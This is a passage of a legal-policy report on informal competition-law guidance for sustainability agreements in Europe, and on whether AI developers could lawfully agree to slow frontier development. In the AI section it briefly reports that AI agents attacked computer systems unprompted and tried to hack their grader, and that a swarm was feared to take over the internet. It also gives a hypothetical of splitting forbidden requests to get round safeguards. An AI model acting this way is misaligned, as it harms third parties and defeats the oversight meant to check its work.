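| Whose benefits count | Buyers of the product, including their share of collective benefits | The same, but society as a whole for environmental damage if buyers receive an appreciable part | UK buyers of the product, but all UK consumers for climate benefits |
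| Who may ask | Firms and associations of firms | Firms, associations and organisations that host an agreement's secretariat | Firms, trade associations, non-governmental organisations and other representatives |
| Enforcement | It takes its letter into account but may still investigate | It does not investigate further "at the moment" | It does not expect to act |
| Fines | In principle none for applicants who rely on the letter in good faith | None | None, and no attempt to disqualify directors |
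| Conditions | The information was accurate and the facts have not materially changed | The applicant informed the ACM in good faith, and the participants help to correct any breach | The firms withheld no important information and adapt the agreement if circumstances change |
| What it publishes | The letter, in a version agreed with the applicant | Its assessment, without business secrets | The letter, after the firms have commented on confidentiality |

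The Belgian authority promises more than the other three. Galli and Santoni report that, under its April 2026 guidelines, its investigators will not open proceedings against firms that submitted a sustainability agreement openly and followed the guidance they received. The other three authorities can still declare a cleared agreement unlawful without fining anyone, and such a decision could help the firms' customers claim damages.

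### Claims by customers

Customers who paid too much because of an unlawful agreement can sue for their loss. JD Supra points out that British firms still face this risk after the CMA gives them informal guidance.

The damages can exceed the fine that the authority has waived. Suppose the paint makers in the earlier example sell 4 million tins a year at €15 each, for revenue of €60 million. If they sell nothing else, the fine can be at most 10% of that, or €6 million. Buyers lose €4 million a year, so after five years they could claim €20 million.

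Buyers might find it hard to collect damages. A household that buys two tins a year loses €2 and will not hire a lawyer. A chain of hardware shops buys enough paint to make a claim worthwhile, but it has lost little if it added the extra euro to its own prices. A representative action, in which an organisation sues on behalf of a large group of customers, is a greater risk to the paint makers. Dutch and British law both allow this. The Court of Justice has confirmed that Dutch courts can hear such actions over app store practices, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *VBB on Competition Law* (2026).

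A clearance letter gives firms some indirect protection against lawsuits. Customers often wait to sue until an authority has found a breach, because they can then use its decision as proof. If the authority has cleared the agreement, customers normally have to prove the breach themselves. Firms lose this protection if the authority later reverses its view. The CMA promised not to fine the Builders Merchants Federation even if it later found that the federation's rating scheme broke the law, but such a finding would give merchants, suppliers or rival rating services a strong basis for a claim.

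Clifford Chance warned that the CMA would increase the risk of lawsuits by publishing details of what firms had told it. A published letter gives claimants a description of the agreement, but it also contains the authority's reasons for expecting little harm, which the firms can quote in their defence. Publication therefore probably affects the risk less than the size of the price increase does.

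No customer seems to have sued over an agreement that one of the three authorities had cleared. This is only mildly reassuring, because none of those agreements clearly left customers worse off. Paint makers who add a euro to every tin face a real risk of being sued, but the risk is largely theoretical for the Dutch coffee companies, whose recycling scheme costs a tiny fraction of the retail price.

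### Judges who see the case differently

A judge may disagree with an authority about the facts as well as the law. The CMA says in its letters that it does not check the applicants' statements with other firms in the market or give a definitive view on whether the agreement is legal. In court, a competitor of the recommended rating service could present evidence that the CMA never saw. The European Commission likewise lets national courts take account of its letters "as they see fit".

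Most of the published letters are fairly safe from a disagreement about the law, because the authority applied ordinary rules and found no appreciable restriction of competition. The CMA's climate change exception is less secure, because the Supreme Court's judgment in *Sainsbury's v Mastercard* casts doubt on it. The CMA relied on the exception in its letters on supermarket suppliers' climate targets and the builders' merchants' rating service to find that each plan could meet the fair share condition. If a court rejected the exception, that part of the CMA's reasoning would no longer hold. The risk seems small for these two plans, because the CMA expected little harm from either, but firms that used the exception to justify a clear loss to customers would face a real risk.

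Austria reduced the same risk by adding to its Cartel Act a presumption that consumers receive a fair share of substantial ecological benefits. Galli and Santoni explain that these benefits may arise in other markets or outside Austria, and include biodiversity, which the CMA left out of its exception. If Austrian paint makers could show that their agreement made a substantial ecological contribution, they would not have to weigh buyers' €2.4 million share of the benefits against buyers' €4 million loss. They would still have to meet the other three conditions.

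Austrian courts have to apply the statute, so unlike a guidance letter, it can defeat a customer's claim. But national law cannot be more lenient than Article 101 towards agreements that affect trade between member states. An agreement that covers the whole Austrian market often affects such trade by making it harder for foreign producers to sell there. The statute therefore gives the strongest protection to small local agreements.

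### Other European authorities

The ACM's letter on natural stone covers an agreement that Flemish companies have also joined, but the ACM's promise does not bind the Belgian authority. The risk that the Belgian authority would act against the agreement is small, because the ACM found no appreciable restriction of competition and the Belgian authority had itself accepted a similar plan on living wages for banana workers.

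Firms run a greater risk if a cross-border agreement is acceptable only under one country's more lenient policy. Galli and Santoni give the example of an animal welfare agreement, which could fall within the Dutch rules but outside the Austrian exemption. The Commission can also take over a case that a national authority is already handling.

The closest precedent is *Schenker* (2013), in which Austrian freight forwarders had coordinated their tariffs for years. An Austrian court had classified the arrangement as a minor cartel that national law allowed, and a law firm had advised them that it was lawful. The Austrian competition authority later sought fines under EU law. The Court of Justice held that relying on a lawyer's advice or a national authority's decision does not exempt firms from a fine.

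The forwarders' clearance concerned only Austrian law, whereas the ACM also considers Article 101. The forwarders' case is still a warning to firms that hold a Dutch letter and operate in several countries. A Commission letter is safer in this respect, because the Commission can consult the national authorities before it answers.

### Facts that change

Firms are more likely to lose their protection because circumstances change than because an authority or court disagrees with the letter. For example, if many more supermarkets joined the Fairtrade purchasing plan, the plan would do more for farmers but could lose the CMA's assurance. Firms can do more to prevent this kind of loss than to prevent a disagreement, but they need someone to keep checking market shares, prices and membership after the letter arrives. If the builders' merchants' scheme needs adjustments and the federation fails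 to make them, the CMA can withdraw its protection against fines "from that point forward", so earlier conduct stays protected.

Authorities can also change their policy. In October 2023 the ACM dropped the draft guidelines under which it had cleared the carbon storage and garden centre agreements. It does not seem to have reopened either case, and its later study of the garden centres was favourable. This suggests an authority is reluctant to act against firms it has reassured, although the ACM had not relied on the most lenient parts of its drafts in these two cases.

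### Foreign law

In December 2024 the ACM cleared a plan by Dutch asphalt producers to make their production more sustainable. Legal 500's *Proceed With Caution* (2026), an article by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites the plan as an example of cooperation that calls for caution in the United States. It advises chemicals and metals companies that jointly moving to lower-temperature production could raise costs across an industry and so attract scrutiny.

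According to Legal 500, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission has argued that any collaboration between competitors that raises prices, reduces choice or cuts output risks causing the harm that antitrust law exists to prevent. Federal and state authorities have acted against sustainability initiatives mainly in oil and gas, transport and consumer goods.

The Dutch asphalt producers have little to fear from foreign competition law if they sell only to Dutch road builders. A shipping company or car manufacturer with American customers has more reason to worry, because those customers can sue for three times their loss. It may have to keep its American business out of an agreement it can lawfully join in Europe. The risk also exists outside the United States, as the Brazilian authority's action against the soybean traders shows.

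### A Belgian clearance and a German objection

On 19 December 2025 the president of the Belgian competition authority informally approved a joint commitment by Belgian coffee suppliers to sell only industrially compostable coffee pods from 12 August 2026, according to Van Bael & Bellis. The suppliers have 90% of the market. An EU packaging regulation would have required the same change about a year and a half later.

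The president concluded that the commitment did not restrict competition between the suppliers. They would still compete on price and coffee quality, and could still compete on other aspects of sustainability, such as how they produce the coffee. They would not exchange sensitive information, and waste treatment would become cheaper.

The upcoming law was probably decisive, because the coffee suppliers only brought forward a choice that the legislator had already made, whereas the Dutch chicken agreement would have removed regular chicken from supermarkets for good. The president's conclusion is still generous, since nearly the whole market agreed to withdraw a product early. Under the Commission's guidelines, firms may agree to reach a legal goal sooner, but they must show that the agreement qualifies for an exemption if it restricts competition.

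Agrardialog, a group of farmers and food retailers in Germany, proposed a surcharge on the price of milk. The surcharge would have depended on farmers' average production costs, but not on how they treated their cows or their land. The German authority objected in early 2022. According to Galli and Santoni, it reasoned that securing farmers' incomes does not directly contribute to environmental protection, lower pesticide use or animal welfare.

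The French wine producers also calculated prices from their costs, and the Commission approved their plan. But the wine producers had to meet an environmental standard higher than the law required, while the German farmers could have collected the surcharge without changing anything.

Competitors that share a formula for turning costs into prices risk a fine even when they have a sympathetic reason for it. In December 2025 the Italian authority fined several iron foundries and their trade association €70 million for coordinating prices, partly through such formulas. Van Bael & Bellis explain that the authority objected to competitors sharing the method for converting costs into final prices, not to monitoring costs. It rejected the pandemic and the war in Ukraine as justifications but reduced the fine because of the crisis in the industry.

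### The car makers' recycling cartel

Authorities continue to punish firms that agree to do less for the environment. In April 2025 the Commission fined 15 car manufacturers and their association €458 million for colluding for more than 15 years over scrapped cars. On the same day the CMA fined ten manufacturers and two trade associations about £78 million for similar conduct in the UK. Mercedes-Benz also took part but paid no fine because it had reported the cartel.

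As part of the collusion, car manufacturers in the UK agreed not to advertise that a car was more recyclable than the law required, so a manufacturer that improved its cars could not use this to win customers. The car makers deliberately removed a possible reward for moving first, whereas paint makers who move first lose customers because buyers look mainly at the price.

Informal guidance could not have protected the manufacturers from fines for this agreement. The authorities would have refused to clear it if the manufacturers had described it honestly, and any clearance they obtained by leaving out the agreement on advertising would not have shielded them.

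### How many letters there are

The three authorities have published 17 clearances under their current rules:

| Year | European Commission | ACM | CMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 1, from October | 1 |
| 2024 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2026 | 0 | 4, up to late July | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 11 | 4 |

The Dutch figures count each agreement on the ACM's list once, even if the ACM published both a letter and a news item about it. They leave out earlier clearances under the drafts. The ACM issued at least three of these in 2022, for carbon storage, garden centres and a joint purchase of wind power by business associations. Galli and Santoni report that in the wind power case the ACM found that the environmental gains outweighed the harm to competition.

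The Commission has issued only two letters in four years, but according to Agence Europe's *Call for feedback on revised antitrust informal guidance notice*, it never issued any under its previous notice, which dated from 2004. Only one of the two letters is mainly about sustainability, and the other concerns car makers' patent licences.

Published letters are an imperfect measure of how often firms ask for clearance, because some applicants withdraw, some receive no answer, and others may change or abandon their plan after a confidential conversation.

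### Why there are so few

The entry conditions explain part of the difference between the authorities. The Netherlands has about 18 million people, yet the ACM has published almost twice as many clearances as the Commission and the CMA together. The ACM does not seem to require a novel question, but the Commission does. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The revised informal guidance regime brings little to the table, if any* (2022) complained that even firms that meet the Commission's strict criteria are not entitled to an answer. The novelty requirement does not explain the low British number, because the CMA does not have one either. However, it does exclude social goals, which would have ruled out the Dutch letter on natural stone, for example.

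Most of the letters concern agreements that barely restrict competition, if at all. The coffee companies and brick makers could perhaps have worked out the answer from the published rules. The authorities might prefer to think that firms rarely need a letter because the general guidance is so clear, but if that were the main reason, the firms that still applied would mostly be those with difficult cases.

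Cost is a more plausible obstacle for small organisations. The Builders Merchants Federation waited more than 13 months for its letter. It also revised its plan, held several calls with the CMA and answered a formal request for information. The CMA refers applicants without a lawyer to a scheme that offers a free first consultation, but one consultation would not cover all this work. Cost is unlikely to explain why large manufacturers rarely apply in their own name, since they can easily afford the work.

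Fear of disclosure fits that pattern better. Firms with a harmless plan risk little by applying, even though the European Commission can use a withdrawn request to open an investigation. Firms whose plan would raise prices would be describing a possible breach to the authority and, after publication, to their customers. They would therefore be the least likely to apply, and they are missing from the published letters.

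Their absence may also mean that few firms wanted such agreements. Snoep, the ACM's chairman, said that many plans fail early for reasons unrelated to competition law. Conventus Law summarised the view of Dutch practitioners that the ACM's policy may appear to matter little in practice. Demand may be weak because firms can make improvements without a formal agreement, as each Dutch supermarket chain eventually did by introducing better chicken.

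Political pressure has probably made firms more cautious since 2025. American authorities have turned against climate cooperation, and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had pledged to align their lending with climate goals, closed in October 2025. But the letters were already rare before then, and the ACM published twice as many clearances in the first seven months of 2026 as in all of 2025, though the numbers are so small that this may be chance. The pressure may have affected international alliances more than national schemes such as the Dutch one for brick pallets.

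Weak demand and fear of disclosure are hard to tell apart, because either would leave the authorities with mostly low-risk applications. Most of the explanations come from lawyers and officials, who do not see the firms that never ask. The authorities could help by publishing how many requests they receive, how many they decline and how many applicants withdraw. If many firms withdrew after first discussing a riskier plan with an authority, weak demand could not be the whole explanation.

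## AI safety agreements under the European rules

Firms seldom tell authorities, let alone the public, about plans that might restrict competition. In September 2026, however, the heads of the leading AI companies publicly discussed whether to jointly slow the development of their most capable models.

### The calls for a slowdown

By June, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had written that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). In July, senior employees of several developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Vanderpool (2026), who takes the quotation from the American lawsuit over the slowdown, adds that the employees asked the government to support a global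 effort.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for it. First, AI systems were increasingly building their own successors, which had made progress much faster since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

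The plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Competition law matters most for the second step. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

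The proposal was to slow progress, which Amodei expressly distinguished from halting the training of models. A second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined legislation that would include speed limits. Anthropic's position had therefore moved some way from the conditional pause it had discussed in June.

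Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported the September proposal on the day it appeared. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it a few days later, arguing that competition already gives developers a reason to build safely. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan reports.

### The reaction in Europe

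Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament on 16 September that she would invite the main AI developers to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). She reasoned that if the people developing the technology thought it was time to slow down, the EU should think so too. According to Stanciuc's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026), she did not name the companies or give a date for the meeting.

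A day later the EU's competition chief took a different view. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the chief also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. A senior American official said enforcers had to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem.

Competition could reduce risk. If many developers supply the market, a flaw in one model affects fewer people, and customers can leave a developer whose model misbehaves. Competition may also keep a few companies from controlling the technology. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, had expressed a similar concern in June, warning that economic, technological and informational power was gathering "in the very same few hands" and that AI was accelerating the trend (MLex (2026) quotes the speech). On 14 September she had also insisted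 that the EU keep its rules for large technology companies and AI even if they caused conflicts with other countries, according to RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026).

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a public authority can slow down every developer by law without letting any of them agree on anything. If developers slow down by agreement, they decide among themselves how fast their market moves. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that the French developer Mistral and other European firms accused their American rivals of using safety to entrench their dominance. An authority would have to take that accusation seriously. According to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), regulators in Europe and the United States are already investigating the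 risk of monopolies in key parts of the AI industry.

It is not publicly known whether any AI developer has asked a European authority for guidance. Firms can approach the Commission in confidence, and outsiders normally learn of a request only when the authority publishes its answer, so a request could be pending. The letters discussed in earlier sections do not deal with AI safety.

An invitation from the Commission's president does not protect developers, because firms remain liable for agreements that a government merely encouraged. American developers are not exempt, since Article 101 can apply to any foreign company with customers in the EU, as Hua and Belfield point out.

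### Is AI safety a sustainability goal?

The Commission's definition of sustainability is broad enough that it could cover AI safety. Its list of goals is not exhaustive and already includes resilient infrastructure, so an agreement to stop AI agents from attacking hospitals or power grids would fit fairly well. An agreement to prevent humans from losing control of AI would have to rely on the more general principle that people today should leave later generations able to meet their own needs. That reading is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested it.

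The developers would not lose much if the Commission decided that an AI safety agreement was not a sustainability agreement. They could still ask for guidance, because the Commission's informal guidance notice covers novel questions of any kind, and they could still claim an exemption under the same four conditions. They would lose the soft safe harbour for sustainability standards, which lets participants agree to a binding minimum. The guidelines have a separate safe harbour for ordinary technical standards, but it covers only standards with no obligation to comply.

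In the Netherlands, AI safety could count as a social goal, so the ACM might accept a request. Its more lenient policy would not help, because the ACM waives full compensation for buyers only where an agreement prevents environmental damage. The ACM also tolerates agreements to comply with binding European sustainability rules that the authorities do not or cannot fully enforce. Developers could try to argue that this covers the safety duties in the EU's AI Act, but they would first have to show that the duties are sustainability rules and that enforcement falls short.

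The CMA's definition excludes AI safety because its guidance covers only environmental goals. A pause would save a lot of electricity and so avoid some emissions, but developers that used this to invoke the climate change exception would be misdescribing their aim. They could approach the CMA under its newer policy of supporting useful collaboration, but they would not have the published promises about fines and directors.

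The three agreements tested below have the same goal, so these answers apply to all three. Their effects on competition differ much more.

### The carmakers' agreement on exhaust cleaning

The Commission's Car Emissions decision of 8 July 2021 is the closest warning for AI developers. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings on cleaning diesel car exhaust. Their system sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust gas to remove nitrogen oxides. More thorough cleaning uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

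Between 2009 and 2014, BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen agreed on the sizes of their cars' AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should drive between AdBlue refills, and exchanged sensitive information about these plans. Each could then be fairly sure that the others would not clean their exhaust better than the law required, although all had the technology to do so. The Commission treated this as a restriction by object and fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

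The manufacturers had not fixed prices or divided up customers. The Commission lowered their fines partly because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. That reason for leniency would not apply to AI developers.

The Commission did not object to cooperation on the standard filler neck, quality standards for AdBlue and joint dosing software, none of which determined how clean a car would be. By analogy, AI developers could agree on a format for incident reports or write testing software together, but they could not agree on how much testing is enough and promise not to do more.

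The carmakers agreed to be less clean, whereas AI developers want to be safer. That difference should protect an agreement that only sets a minimum level of safety, but it would give much less protection to an agreement to limit how fast models become more capable. Article 101's list of prohibited agreements includes those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and an agreement to slow AI progress limits technical development whatever its purpose.

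### Sharing threat information and testing models together

Under the first agreement, developers warn each other about attacks on their models and about dangerous behaviour they have observed. They also arrange joint tests of new models before release.

Whether the warnings restrict competition depends on what they contain. In a hypothetical example, a developer discovers that criminals get round its safeguards by splitting a forbidden request into several harmless ones. Its competitors need to know how the attack works and how to recognise and block it, but not which customers it affected, when the developer will release its next model, or how much computing power training that model will take. Competitors that exchange plans about future products or prices may restrict competition by object. They learn almost nothing about how a rival will compete from a description of an attack, so an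 agreement limited to such descriptions probably does not restrict competition.

Joint testing is riskier because a company that tests a competitor's unreleased model learns what the model can do and roughly when it will go on sale. The developers can avoid this by having an outsider run the tests and tell the other developers only what they need for their safety work.

Outside testers, however, could pass information between competing developers. Amodei wants evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to have ongoing access to each developer's training processes. If the same people worked inside three competing companies, they would know more about the plans of all three than anyone else in the industry. An evaluator that knowingly passed such information on could itself be liable, as the CMA warned 3Keel, so it should use separate teams and decide in advance what they may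 tell each other.

The soft safe harbour covers standards, so it does not apply to the warnings. It could apply to a common testing method, which should have little effect on the price of a model. The condition about access would need more thought, because if only the largest developers received the warnings, the models of smaller competitors such as Mistral would be easier to attack, which would give the largest developers an advantage. But the developers cannot publish a detailed warning immediately, because attackers could use it. They could share it with any developer that can show it will keep the information secure, and publish a version without the details once everyone has fixed the problem.

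If an authority did find a restriction, the developers would have a good case for an exemption. An attack that works on one model may work on others, and each developer sees only the attacks on its own models. Warnings protect the people who use the models, so there is little need to count benefits to anyone else. The developers would still compete on price and capability. They might also be able to use the EU's block exemption for joint research, for instance when developing new test methods together. Competitors generally lose that exemption above a combined market share of 25%.

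Hua and Belfield reached a similar view in 2021. They say that cooperation such as incident sharing and safety benchmarks can benefit every company, and conclude that careful structuring should keep most cooperation on AI from running into serious problems under competition law. The authorities' later letters on coffee capsules and natural stone support their view of this kind of agreement, because in both cases the ACM accepted an information exchange controlled by an outsider.

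The agreement would risk breaching competition law if it also covered what developers tell the public. AI developers that agreed not to publish unfavourable test results about each other, or not to advertise their own better results, would be doing much the same as the car manufacturers that agreed to keep quiet about recycling.

### A minimum safety standard before release

Under the second agreement, no participant would release a new frontier model until an independent evaluator had tested it. The evaluator would check whether the model can help someone carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and whether its safeguards work.

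This does not look like a restriction by object if the standard is really a minimum, meaning that each developer remains free to test for longer, refuse to release a model that passed, and tell customers that its own safeguards are better. The assessment would change if the developers agreed not to do more than the standard requires, as the carmakers did. Jointly pressuring an outsider to withdraw a model that does not meet the standard would also be a restriction by object, according to the Commission's guidelines.

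A group with more than 20% of the market can use the soft safe harbour only if the standard does not significantly raise prices or significantly reduce quality. The leading developers together would almost certainly exceed 20%. The price condition should not be difficult to meet. If a developer paid €20 million for the tests and earned €4 billion from the model, even passing on the whole cost would raise its prices by only 0.5%, less than the increase in shirt prices that the Commission accepted in its clothing label example.

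The effect on quality is harder to judge. The tests may delay a model by some weeks, which matters when a competitor's model could overtake it within months. Strict safeguards may also make a model refuse harmless requests, which would make it a worse product for a chemistry teacher or a security researcher. But a model that is harder to misuse is a better product for most customers. The Commission does not define a significant fall in quality, and its examples about packaging and washing machines help little with this kind of trade-off.

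Access could also be a problem. Some developers, including Mistral, publish their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) so that anyone can run and modify the models. They would have to stop publishing weights to meet a standard that required developers to monitor users or switch off a model after release. A standard that sets the level of safety and lets each developer choose the method would be much easier to defend.

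If the standard falls outside the safe harbour and appreciably restricts competition, the developers need an exemption, and their hardest task would be showing that the agreement is indispensable. Europe had already written much of Amodei's plan into law in August 2025, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Since then, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Because each developer already has these duties, they could justify an exemption only by the part of their standard that goes substantially further, or that achieves the same result sooner or more cheaply.

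An authority could also use the developers' own statements against them. In the November essay, Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice, attracts employees and customers as a result, and leads others to copy it. He writes that these effects are very strong. Hua and Belfield likewise call responsible development an essential parameter of competition between AI companies. In the chicken case, the ACM rejected the first-mover argument because supermarkets were already competing on animal welfare, and Zuckerberg's objection to the slowdown follows the same reasoning.

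Amodei also writes that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, so the developers would have to show which effect is stronger for each rule in their standard. Embedded evaluators are a weak candidate, because Anthropic introduced them alone. A long test period is a better candidate, because a developer that waits two months loses sales every day, while customers may never learn which accident the wait prevented.

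The other conditions are easier to meet. A model's users benefit when it does not leak their data or attack their computers, and those benefits count in full. The developers would still compete on capability, price and reliability.

### A joint delay or pause

Under the third agreement, the leading developers hold back new models for a fixed time, or stop training them. Felstead discusses three designs under American law, based on a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has found a solution. The designs would probably fare as follows in Europe:

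| Design | Felstead on American law | Probable result under Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Little concern, because there is no agreement | Lawful if the decisions are independent, but public statements can lead to a concerted practice |
| Each developer has a contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | More defensible, but still close to a joint restraint | An authority would probably look through the auditor to the competitors behind it |
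| The developers sign a pausing agreement | May be illegal whatever its justification | Probably a restriction by object, which can qualify for an exemption only in theory or in very unusual cases |

The first design is somewhat riskier in Europe than it may seem. A company can normally announce its plans in public without breaking Article 101, but the Commission warns in its guidelines that competitors may reach a common understanding by responding to each other's announcements. A company that says it will pause if its rivals do, and then hears from several of them within a day, is close to this situation. The statements of September 2026 did not necessarily break the law, because they supported a general idea without specifying who would delay what or for how long, and each developer may have gone on as before.

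A signed agreement to pause has little chance of avoiding the by-object category, even if its safety goal is genuine, because a pause directly and intentionally limits output and innovation. The soft safe harbour is also unavailable, since a limit on how much firms produce is not a standard.

Developers could not rely on the exception for legitimate objectives either, although it has helped sports federations. The Court of Justice ruled in its *Superleague* judgment of December 2023 that this exception does not apply to restrictions by object. Developers would therefore need an exemption, which is available in principle even for restrictions by object.

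They would first have to show that the pause brings benefits. Amodei argues that developers could use an extra year or two to study current models and greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. This argument is stronger than it would have been in 2023, when, as Amodei points out, models were too weak to show most of the behaviour that worries researchers now. But Anthropic itself warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. The benefit therefore depends heavily on who takes part, and a pause among four American companies might bring none.

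The pause must also be indispensable. The Commission would probably ask why a developer whose model fails a test cannot pause on its own, why the others must stop too, and why an agreement is needed. It has its own powers over the same models under the AI Act, and it holds that governments should deal with harm to outsiders mainly through regulation. Developers could reply that legislation takes years and the danger may come sooner. They can in any case ask for a law together, since a binding rule would leave them nothing to agree on. Even the consumers suing them in California do not object to such joint requests, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

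A complete pause by every leading developer could also fail the condition on remaining competition, because capability is one of the main things they compete on. But they would still compete on price and service for existing models. A short delay triggered by a failed test would leave much more competition than an open-ended halt.

Hua and Belfield examine OpenAI's Assist Clause, which raises similar questions. In it, OpenAI undertook to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building highly advanced AI first. Hua and Belfield recognise that a company might effectively have to shut down its business, and think the extreme risks can justify such sacrifices. This is easy to accept when the sacrifice is the company's own profits, but the fair share condition concerns what customers sacrifice.

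### How much a delay would have to reduce the risk

This example uses invented numbers. The developers agree to delay their next models by a few months. Having to use older models costs each of their 100 million users in the EU €10, for a total harm of €1 billion. The developers fear an accident that would cost the EU €10 trillion, and they expect the delay to make it less likely.

If all the benefits count, the delay has to reduce the probability of the accident by at least 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000 (€1 billion divided by €10 trillion).

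If only the users' share of the loss counts, the relevant figure is about €2.2 trillion, assuming the loss falls equally on the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants, of whom 100 million are users. The delay then has to reduce the probability of the loss by €1 billion divided by €2.2 trillion, or about 0.045 percentage points. Each user would give up €10 to reduce the chance of losing roughly €22,000 by that amount.

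The second figure is the relevant one under the present rules, because the CMA counts benefits to everyone only for climate change and the ACM relaxes its requirements only for environmental damage. The developers would also have to persuade the Commission that users overlap substantially with the people who benefit. All users benefit, but they make up less than a quarter of those who do, and the Commission considers an overlap less likely when benefits are spread across a large section of society.

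The table shows the required reduction in percentage points if the numbers change:

| Situation | All benefits count | Only the users' share counts |
|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 0.01 | 0.045 |
| The delay costs each user €100 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| The accident would cost €300 billion | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Both changes together | 3.3 | 15 |

In the earlier example, the outcome for the paint makers depended on whose benefits counted. For an AI safety agreement, that choice changes the required reduction by a factor of 4.5, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the other numbers. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI often differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A more generous rule on collective benefits would therefore help AI developers less than it would help firms that want to clean up a river.

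The cost to users is uncertain too. A figure of €10 may be about right for someone who uses a chatbot to write letters, but far too low for a company that would have saved thousands of hours of work. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If so, some patients could die because of a delay of some months, and the developers could hardly leave those deaths out of the calculation.

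### Who could substantiate the figure

The law does not rule out counting a lower risk as a benefit. When the ACM put a price on fine dust in the coal plants case, it could not have named the people who would fall ill without the closures. Researchers can compare illness in places with more and less dust, but no similar comparison is possible for a delay in AI development. An accident on the feared scale has also never happened.

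The developers know their models best, but they also have an interest in a delay, which could spare them the expense of racing each other and help them stay ahead of smaller competitors. An authority would therefore want to see the internal documents on which they based their estimate, including those written before they considered asking for an exemption.

Outside evaluators are more independent, and their tests can show whether a model is able to break into a computer network or tries to deceive its supervisors. METR also investigated the incident with OpenAI's agents. Such findings are good evidence that a danger exists, but they do not establish the probability of a €10 trillion loss. An evaluator whose income depends on developers may also have interests of its own.

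The Commission would give more weight to reports by public authorities. The obvious bodies to ask would be the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests them. Either could say whether a longer test period would have caught known failures. They might be reluctant to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. A survey of experts would produce an estimate, but it wouldn't establish whether the experts are right.

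Developers may do better to break the estimate into parts. In another invented example, evaluators find that one in 20 new models has a serious flaw that developers could repair during the delay. If one in 100 of these flaws would otherwise cause the accident, the delay reduces the risk by 0.05 percentage points, just enough to compensate the users. If only one in 200 would, the reduction is 0.025 points and the agreement fails. After a year or two, evaluators could support the one-in-20 figure with test results, but the share of flaws that would cause the accident would remain a judgement, and the outcome would depend on it.

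A smaller and more familiar danger, such as a large cyberattack, would be easier to prove. Insurers and security agencies have records of what these attacks cost, and evaluators can measure how much a model helps an attacker. If developers based their case on a €300 billion attack, they would have to show a reduction of 1.5 percentage points, over 30 times the figure in the original illustration, but they would have some data to support it.

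The developers would also have to consider that the Commission enforces the AI Act as well as Article 101. If a company gave it an estimate showing that releasing a model on schedule carried a real chance of disaster, the Commission might itself decide to restrict the model.

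## Designing informal clearance for AI safety agreements

A government that wants AI developers to check their safety agreements with it in advance could copy much of the European procedure. It would have to answer faster, keep some details secret for longer, and define AI safety, which none of the three European authorities has done. The United States would probably also need legislation, because a letter from an American agency does not stop customers from suing for three times their loss.

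### Which dangers to cover

The Commission's definition of sustainability is open enough to cover new problems. An equally open definition of AI safety would let developers present almost any joint restriction as a safety measure. A closed list of risks would be easier to police but might omit new ones.

One detailed list is in an American bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July. It covers six risks:

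- A hostile country steals, copies or weaponises AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a likely significant impact on security or public health.
- People substantially lose their ability to monitor, control or switch off an AI system.
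- AI improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes.
- Outsiders can gain unauthorised access to AI, which either creates such a risk or benefits a hostile country.

The hostile countries are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains.

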